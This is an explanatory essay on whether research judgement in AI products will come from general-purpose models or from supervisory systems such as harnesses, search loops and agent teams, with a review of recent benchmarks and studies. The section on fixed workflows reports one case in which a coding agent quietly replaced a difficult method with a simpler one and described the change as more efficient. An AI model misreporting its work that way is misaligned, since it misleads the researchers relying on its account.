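# Whether general-purpose AI models or specialised supervisory systems will carry open-ended research ability

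## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now do much of the work of scientific research, especially in fields where the experiments run on a computer. They write the code, run it, fix what breaks and report the results. Research also takes judgement about what to investigate, which experiment would settle a doubt, whether a result is real, and when an idea has failed. It is not yet clear whether AI products will get that judgement from the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and sell, or from separate systems built on top of those models to direct them.

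Suppose a scientist has a method for training image classifiers that works well on photographs of animals but badly on satellite pictures, and asks an AI research product why. Among other possible causes, the satellite pictures may be mislabelled, the objects in them may be too small, or some setting may suit only the photographs. Each guess suggests experiments, and each experiment takes an hour of computing. Some part of the product has to choose the first experiment. If the error rate then falls by two points, it has to judge whether it has found the cause or the improvement was luck. It also has to decide when to stop, which might be after three hours with a sound explanation or after thirty with an admission that none of the guesses held up. The scientist sees only a text box and a report, and can't tell from them which part of the product made these decisions.

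### How a model gets its abilities

The obvious candidate is the model itself. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that store whatever the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training adjusts these weights in stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights whenever it makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet very good at carrying out a job.

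The model learns to do jobs during post-training. Developers may show it examples of good work to copy. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Suppose a model tries one programming task eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of one common recipe, training makes each passing attempt more likely with a strength of 0.75, its margin over the average, and each failing attempt less likely with a strength of 0.25. The process then repeats with other tasks, many thousands of times. The model can learn this way without anyone writing down how to program well, though someone has to supply the score.

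Software is easy to check, because a program can run the tests. A reward that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward, and progress has been easiest to see on tasks with this kind of check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model must fix without breaking anything else.

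No such program exists for the satellite problem. A test can confirm that the experiment's code runs, but not that checking the labels first was a wise use of an hour. Anthropic writes that the quality of research depends on the task, and that experts may disagree about whether a piece of work is complete. Research is open-ended when no automatic check shows whether a step was right, so the researcher has to choose questions, methods and stopping points by judgement. People in the field often call the core of that judgement research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

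Developers can still score such work with a rubric judge, a second model that marks each attempt against written criteria. Anthropic advises checking these judges against human experts frequently, which suggests that trust in them is limited. Much of the disagreement about whether training can give a model research taste is about whether these scores are good enough to train on.

### What surrounds the model

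A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to run an experiment. The model writes a request, for example to retrain the classifier on only those satellite pictures whose labels two people have checked. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes this cycle as reasoning, acting through a tool, observing the result and repeating. A tool is anything the surrounding program can operate for the model, such as a command line or a search engine. An agent is a model working in this loop.

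The surrounding program and everything that comes with it make up the harness. Many writers say "scaffold" for the same thing. Osmani counts in it the standing instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the sealed-off machine on which the code runs, the rules for summarising old material when the model's input fills up, and the checks that fire automatically after each edit. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, put it as a formula:

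A = ⟨M, H⟩

Here A is the agent, M the model or models, and H the harness. The paper divides H into six jobs: what the model observes, what stays in its working context, how the loop runs, which actions are possible, where the state of the work is stored, and how results are checked and controlled.

Harnesses vary widely in how much they settle in advance. A thin one only passes commands out and results back, so the choice of the first satellite experiment comes from the model's weights. A thick one might require five rival explanations before any experiment starts, give each to a separate copy of the model, assign another copy to criticise them, and block the final report until two experiments agree. A fair share of the judgement in that system comes from a programmer who never saw the satellite pictures. The harness can also control when the work stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold,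 and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* treats the decision to stop as part of the harness's job, and Osmani describes a harness that intercepts the model's attempt to finish and gives it the original task again with a cleared context.

The direction can also come from another model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a system in which many agents pursue their own lines of research under a separate AI supervisor. The supervisor is instructed to keep each agent on its approved direction for at least 60 ticks, the system's unit of time, and not to propose research questions or code changes. The supervisor therefore judges when an agent should give up on an idea, and the agents make the other research judgements.

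A supervisory system is anything outside a general-purpose model that directs its research, whether code, written instructions or another model. "Supervisory" here means directing the work, not human oversight, and the system may run with no person watching. The model it directs is the inner model. A trained supervisor is a separately trained model whose weights hold the directing judgement. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Faraday, a small model trained to direct a larger one.

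### Where it sits, who builds it, who may use it

Asking whether the labs or the specialists will win combines at least three questions. The first is where the research ability sits, which could be in the weights of a general-purpose model, in another model's weights, or in code. The second is whether it is built by a specialist or by a frontier lab, meaning one of the few companies that train the most capable models. The third is who is allowed to use it, the public or only the company that made it.

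Where research ability sits does not determine who builds it or who can use it. Claude Code is a harness made by Anthropic, a frontier lab, so ability that lives in code need not belong to a specialist. *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (2026) presents SAIL, a model for literature research, scientific programming and longer investigations. Its ability sits in specialised weights built by a group called IQuest Research, which is not a frontier lab. The model has 35 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and anyone may download them. The team still depended on the big labs, because it relied on agents running on frontier models to diagnose SAIL's failures and construct new training tasks. SAIL can do research itself without directing a larger model, so a specialised model need not be a supervisor.

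A lab could train excellent research taste into its general-purpose model and keep the model for its own staff. The ability would then be in general-purpose weights, but the scientist with the satellite pictures could not use it. Companies do deploy systems internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the public's limited knowledge of those systems among the main gaps in the evidence.

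The border between model and harness also shifts. Osmani points out that labs increasingly post-train models with the harness in the loop, so that the models get better at exactly the actions the harness offers. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang considers whether a future product sold as a language model might be a scaffold internally. Customers might then be unable to tell which part of the product made the choices.

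### How the two sides earn money

A frontier lab spends heavily on training a model and then sells access to it. Individuals pay for subscriptions, and other companies pay for an API, a metered connection through which their software sends text to the model and gets text back. A specialist buys that access, builds a system on it and sells the system. Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an industry essay from late 2025, calls the first kind of company a model lab and the second an agent lab. The prices it describes make the second business attractive. Subscribers grumble at paying $20 a month for a chatbot, while an agent lab can charge $2,000 a month, or a fee per result, if its product measurably replaces some human labour. The agent lab keeps what is left after paying for the model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was valued at $29 billion at the time.

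Companies that make general-purpose models also sell specialised products, and some specialists train their own models. Latent Space put Claude Code's revenue at $1 billion a year, and described Cursor and Cognition, another maker of programming agents, training their own models from open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The specialist's supplier is therefore also a competitor, and possibly a growing one. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* discusses a revenue model for OpenAI by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which leaves out API sales and assumes that most of the money will come from products that automate work directly. FutureSearch's reason is that API revenue depends on how well the firms building on OpenAI's models do, which is harder to predict.

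Some specialists now sell research judgement. Inherent, the company behind Faraday, raised $50 million in 2026. In The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*, Inherent investor Danny Rimer of Index Ventures says that AI can't yet "figure out which questions are worth asking". Rimer has a financial interest in that being true, but he clearly describes the gap such a company hopes to fill before the labs do.

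### Why forecasters care

Most of the interest in this question concerns research on AI itself. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that AI progress would speed up massively if AI could do all of this research. It adds, however, that the trends forecasters extend into the future rely on things that are easy to measure. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected an example within a year or two of a model training its successor from end to end, probably with a model behind the frontier at first. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 expert workshop, records the opposing view that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR (2025), which tests AI systems, found enough disagreement about what its own kind of measurements imply to start a pilot study of it with the Forecasting Research Institute.

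Judgement matters so much to these forecasts because speeding up engineering alone can only shorten a research project so much. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeals to Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose engineering takes half the time of a research project and AI does that half a hundred times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its former time, which makes it a little under twice as fast. To go much faster than that, the other half has to speed up too.

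If the other half comes from general-purpose weights, research ability arrives with the labs' model releases, and a test of each new model should show it. If it comes from supervisory systems, ability can jump between releases, and a test of the model alone will miss the jump. Something like this has already happened on a narrower task, improving an open-weight model by further training, which PostTrainBench measures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% without any special harness and 44.7% inside Locus, a harness from the company Intology. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, at 41.8%. Anyone who had tested only Opus 5 would have underrated what a customer could get out of it. But a program can compute the PostTrainBench score, so the result is weak evidence on whether a harness can supply taste.

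The answer also affects how widely research ability spreads, and guesses about this conflict. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues think the way scaffolds and models interact may concentrate the AI industry further, though they label this as speculation. Noeri, a start-up with $110 million from investors, is betting on many small specialised models, and cites its founders' work on a small model that directs other models. Discussing Noeri in *Import AI 482*, Clark asks what it would mean if a broader set of actors defined the frontier, instead of a handful of companies with massive models. Research ability could also spread unevenly across subjects. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which the best people work on automating AI research and public models perform well below their potential at unrelated tasks. If so, a chemist might need a specialised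 system long after an AI researcher had stopped needing one.

Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck in an agent's performance lies in the model, the harness or the coupling between them, though they ask this about agents of every kind. Gundlach and colleagues say the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. AI as Normal Technology puts the question most plainly for research specifically. It aims to measure how quickly "more targeted training and scaffold improvements" could overcome the weaknesses it found in agents' judgement, and it plans to repeat its tests regularly. Since each test runs a model inside a harness, a better result could come from either, and telling them apart would mean changing one while holding the other fixed.

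## What makes research open-ended, and how well models do it

Sometimes a researcher can run a program to check whether a step was right. The check is conclusive only if it requires no expert judgement and passing it means the researcher has achieved what they wanted. Research is open-ended to the extent that the decisions it depends on lack a conclusive check.

A review panel's verdict on a paper is a judgement, however good it is, and so is a rubric judge's score, even though a computer produces it. The second condition is easier to overlook. A program can confirm a two-point fall in the satellite classifier's error rate, but the scientist wanted to know why the method fails on satellite pictures, and a lower error rate doesn't explain that.

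Even a good check takes judgement to build. Before Anthropic ran an experiment in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, it had to remove patterns that would have let a bad method score well. For example, it balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding questions, so that difficulty alone did not predict whether an answer was right.

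Open-ended work calls for judgement that no program can confirm, but it need not be hard, long or original. Choosing between two project proposals may take ten minutes, and repeating an old experiment on new data is not original, yet both require such judgement. Work that a program can check can also be as hard and as original as anything in science.

### Four cases

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution on September 8, 2026, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The proof has been checked by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier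 ones by fixed rules.

If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. With a checker, the people running such a search can keep the attempt that passes and throw away the rest without reading most of it, so many attempts can make up for a lot of missing taste.

It can't make up for all of it, because someone or something still has to choose an approach worth spending 88 hours on. In this case, people dispute who chose it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if the method came from people, they made the choice that a proof checker was least able to evaluate.

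Speeding up a program is a simpler case, because anyone can time the old and new versions and compare their outputs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that used such a task. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Someone has to decide beforehand how much accuracy a faster script may lose, but scripts within that limit can then be ranked by running time alone.

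Replicating a published result is a mixed case. With the original code and data, a replicator can run the code and compare the numbers. A replicator who has only the paper must guess whatever it leaves out, such as how the authors cleaned their data or when they stopped training. The published number is then an imperfect check. Two wrong guesses may cancel out and produce a match, and a mismatch may come from a wrong guess or from an error in the original. The replicator has to judge which it is, and how many more guesses are worth the computing time. (Replication is what Falck and colleagues trained Faraday to direct.)

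Researchers have no way to test whether a question is worth pursuing when they choose it. It may prove fruitful years later, but by then nobody can see what the rejected questions would have yielded. Researchers usually rely on expert opinion instead, and experts disagree even about finished work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

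### Two whole projects, graded by the people who had done them

Most of the evidence that agents can match human researchers comes from tasks whose results can be readily checked. Kirgis and colleagues wanted evidence from tasks without such a check, and they didn't want to rely on conference reviewers who might know little about the subject. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer and can't have memorised it, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

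They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about how a language model's personas, the characters it can take on, are structured and how far anyone can control them. The other is about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables, which means noticing when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The scientist with the satellite pictures has a similar problem.

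The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting GPUs, its own computer and access to the open web. It could start subagents, copies of the model with a fresh context. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Nobody gave it hints about either question. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable final draft.

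The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

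The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also began well as researchers. Both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the reviewers and their co-authors had started with.

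The trouble came when those first hypotheses ran into difficulty. AI as Normal Technology, whose writers belong to the study's core team, says the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. They found five recurring failures:

- **Misjudging the standard.** The agents discarded promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They then presented the weak negative results as findings.
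- **Answering criticism without new ideas.** In fifteen rounds of revision the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Not starting again.** The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, and spent them defending the conclusion that no detector of this kind could work.
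- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The one working on personas had set aside about 42 hours for exploration and stopped after five.
- **Losing track of instructions.** Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference whatever their quality. One agent never used the paid review that its instructions called for.

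Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which they set up to send the agent back to work with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. The agent found a real dataset with a real shift in it, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it also ran experiments too small to settle anything, and again produced no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and testing its best candidate at scale only after spending most of the money.

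The repeat makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenClaw explains the result, and so does the way the agents used subagents. The agents could have started over by handing the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. According to the logs, they rarely did this, though they used subagents constantly for other jobs. A harness that forced a restart, instead of leaving the choice to the model, might have done better. But writing such a harness also takes judgement. When the team asked Fable 5 to improve theirs using the logs of earlier trial runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples.

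Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, its reviews could serve as a reward, and reinforcement learning might close the gap. They also urge caution, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. The reviewing subagent was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright.

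There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. It covers only two questions, both in machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have marked down a different approach. The core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and says so. The agent had to produce a paper and had no way to report that it had failed, which may have pushed it towards writing up negative results. The human authors also had months and far more computing power, but this objection seems the weakest, because the OpenClaw agents didn't use what they had, and the graders criticised the choice of experiments, not the number.

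The age of the models is a more serious problem. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both well behind the best models of December 2026. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model. The team plans a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are also no longer the newest models.

### Designing the experiment

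Newer models have improved most clearly in the middle of the research process, between receiving a question and reporting an answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but measures only the last two.

Each of TasteVal's eight tasks is a fixed problem from AI research. The model being tested chooses an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model then chooses what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't score well merely because it programs well. A run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

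Sherburn measures taste by how much serial experimental computing a researcher needs to reach an expert's score. A researcher who needs half as much as the expert has a taste multiplier of 2. The expert baseline is the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited specialists, with at least two per task. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, which means it needed about 43% of the best expert's computing. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval is wide, running from 1.15, barely ahead of the expert, to 4.37.

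Sherburn's multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, but the final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. So models have quickly become better at reaching a given result in fewer experiments, while the best result they can reach has improved at the same pace as before.

These results are hard to compare with the shadow evaluations, partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and partly because the tasks are easier to check. Sherburn calls the tasks open-ended, and no program sets the model's next experiment. But each task has a score, whereas in the question about personas the agent also had to work out what would count as an answer. Both OpenClaw agents misjudged the standard, which is harder to do on TasteVal.

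*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes a political science test that has no score. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could answer it. Each model tried 15 times, which produced over 260 usable proposals.

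The human standard was James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall's doctorate. The models received summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics, chosen because they didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own question and which study would teach more about something important in American politics.

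The models went from poor to excellent at design in about two years. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026 almost every new frontier model beat Snyder, because the models had learned to look for natural experiments, situations where chance or an arbitrary rule has already created comparable groups. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate at 93%.

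Nobody carried out these proposals, though. A design that looks convincing can still fail because the records don't exist or the arbitrary rule had exceptions, and the agents in the shadow evaluations handled this kind of problem badly.

### Choosing the question

The same models did much worse on the second question. According to 杨, no model released before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons on the importance of the question, and none of OpenAI's models has done so since. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was strong on design, did worse than some cheaper models. Only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder. Its successor, Fable 5.2, did not, but with 15 proposals per model, the difference between the two may be luck.

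The two scores may also conflict, because each model chose its question and its design together. A narrow question with a convenient natural experiment will score well on design and poorly on importance, so a model that has learned to look for natural experiments might raise one score while lowering the other. The data can't show whether that happened, but it would explain how Astra could do so well on one and so badly on the other.

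Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among their human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be definite enough for a model to learn to aim at, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the graders could tell which proposals came from a machine. The first would be more convincing if the graders had answered at random, which would have put every model near 50%. But Hall and Myers report that graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than those in leading research, so the graders seem to share at least a rough preference.

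Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to deal with disagreement before testing any model. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, built at Anthropic, measures whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. This gave 45 usable questions, for which Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals.

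Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about.

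Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The figure was 60% for Fable 5 and about 41% for the weakest models. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score within about ten points of 50% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance and no other model detectably beat chance. The models were failing on comparisons that should have been among the easier ones, since the selection favoured clear cases.

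Some of the failure looks fixable. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned as long as it could, though it was the only model to gain from extra reasoning in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to reward a proposal for answering the question it was written for, even though they were told not to dwell on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that models trained to follow instructions keep doing so in work where a better researcher would question them. Kirgis and colleagues connect the agents' lack of creativity to a similar failure to question the premise of a request.

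TASTE measures agreement with ten people early in their careers, who might mark down the most original proposal. It also dates from August 2026, before Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. A model that does badly on TASTE could still write good proposals, but it would have trouble picking the best of them, which an AI system that directs research has to do constantly.

### Research work inside a frontier lab

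OpenAI has published figures on what its own researchers hand over to agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a step towards a full automated researcher. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

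OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. Plans are shorter than programs, so that share would be small even if agents did plenty of planning, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account of who makes the decisions.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main numbers from OpenAI's second report, published in November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

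The gap between those last two figures shows again that a task can be difficult without being open-ended. Tests and timers can check much of the code that serves a model, yet agents still fail at most of that work.

These rates also leave out much of what makes research open-ended. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system read work sessions and classify them as successes or failures, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. A session spent working out whether a line of research was worth continuing would often have no clear outcome and so be left out. If OpenAI counted the same way in November, the 46% describes work that had a reasonably clear outcome and that researchers had chosen to delegate. Even among the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report, more than half involved at least one human intervention. In a November report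 for TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

### The newest models

Evidence on the models of late 2026 comes mostly from tasks with checkable results. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on a race to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Hall and Myers note that METR has begun to include fuzzier tasks, such as rating critiques of philosophical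 arguments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

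## Kinds of supervisory system

The agents in the shadow evaluations could run experiments but rarely started over when an idea failed. One way to get better research is to wait for a better model, and another is to add a supervisory system. The four main kinds of supervisory system are fixed workflows, search loops, teams of agents with assigned roles, and trained supervisors. They differ mainly in where the judgement comes from, and many systems combine more than one kind.

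### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps of a research project and their order in advance. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, The AI Scientist, which turns a broad topic in machine learning into a finished paper. A model builds an archive of ideas, each with a plan for testing it, and the system discards any that look too similar to published work. It then runs experiments, writes the paper section by section and reviews it.

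The system runs experiments in four stages. It gets a basic prototype working, tunes the prototype's settings, carries out the main research plan, and then runs ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Each stage builds a tree of experiments, in which a new branch improves or repairs the code of an earlier one. At the end of a stage, a model picks the most promising branch, and the next stage starts from there.

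The programmer's judgement is easiest to see in the stopping rules. The first stage ends when the prototype runs. Tuning ends when the training curves settle and the code works on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. None of these rules depends on whether the idea is good, so the inner models have to judge that. In one version, the model rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

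Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. One of the three papers scored high enough to be accepted, and the other two did not. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, reports that the successful paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written ones. People did not edit the papers, but they chose the most promising outputs at each stage.

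*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a smaller pipeline in which people also decided when to stop. Three of its four projects failed. The pipeline had an agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but the agent seldom ran because people ended most of the failing experiments themselves. The models also tended to replace difficult methods with easier ones. When one training run hit its time limit after 1% of its steps, the coding agent switched to a simpler method and described the change as more efficient. A stopping rule that checks only whether the code runs would count that as success.

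### Search loops

A search loop replaces most of this planning with a score. The user supplies a working program and another program that scores it, and a model repeatedly rewrites the working program.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs a loop that draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration. The loop puts their code and scores into a prompt, and a model proposes edits. The loop then applies the edits, runs the scoring program and stores the result, so that good programs can become parents of later ones.

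*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

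The system keeps or discards ideas based on their score, but people choose the problem and define the score. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez Serrano suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve worked on and advised on how to state them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers designed an environment, did a small run, and checked the results on data that the loop had not used. They worked out why those results lagged behind the score before doing a larger run.

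Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) reduces the idea to three files. The first, which stays fixed, prepares the data and scores the results. The second trains a small language model, and the agent may edit any part of that file. The third contains the agent's instructions, written by a person. The agent changes the training code, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. Otherwise it restores the old version. It can run about 100 experiments a night. Garry's List shows a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, including a smaller batch size and a longer cooldown at the end of training. In a two-day run, according to Verdent, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that together cut a standard training job from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

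A keep-or-discard rule is simple to apply, but it throws away any change that would help only in combination with another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) found that the rule forces a greedy search, in which each change must improve on the current best result, and that this affected the kinds of hypotheses the agent proposed. A programmer can make the rule slightly more cautious. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) used the same pattern to speed up a chemistry program, and its loop rejected changes that failed to carry over to a second set of molecules, recording them as not generalising.

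### Teams with assigned roles

Many research questions have no score to optimise. Google's Co-Scientist, built on its Gemini models, handles them by giving copies of a model different jobs and having them debate. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that reads a scientist's goal and divides the work among the other agents. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and rates them using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they have beaten. Another agent rewrites the hypotheses to improve them, and the tournament continues.

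In one test, researchers asked Co-Scientist why a family of genetic elements is found in many species of bacteria. It proposed that the elements interact with the tails of various viruses, a finding the researchers had already made but not yet published. It also proposed drug combinations for a form of leukaemia, and these worked on cells in the laboratory. Experts took part in all three of its laboratory tests, and in the bacterial test they chose a question they knew had an interesting answer.

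Robin, from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, also learns from experiments. Its agents Crow and Falcon search the literature, and Finch analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, and a model acting as judge compared ways of studying them. The winning plan was to look for drugs that help cells in the retina engulf debris. Robin then ranked 30 existing drugs, and scientists tested the top five. One of them worked, and after analysing the data Robin suggested ripasudil, a related drug that Japan has approved for glaucoma.

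Ripasudil worked better still, increasing engulfing 7.5-fold in Finch's analysis but 1.75-fold in the human analysis. Finch relied heavily on prompts from experts. The scientists did all the laboratory work, replaced the test material Robin had suggested with beads that were easier to get, and decided when to stop.

The programmer writes the roles in these teams and the model fills them, so the model itself chooses between two hypotheses, under instructions to be critical.

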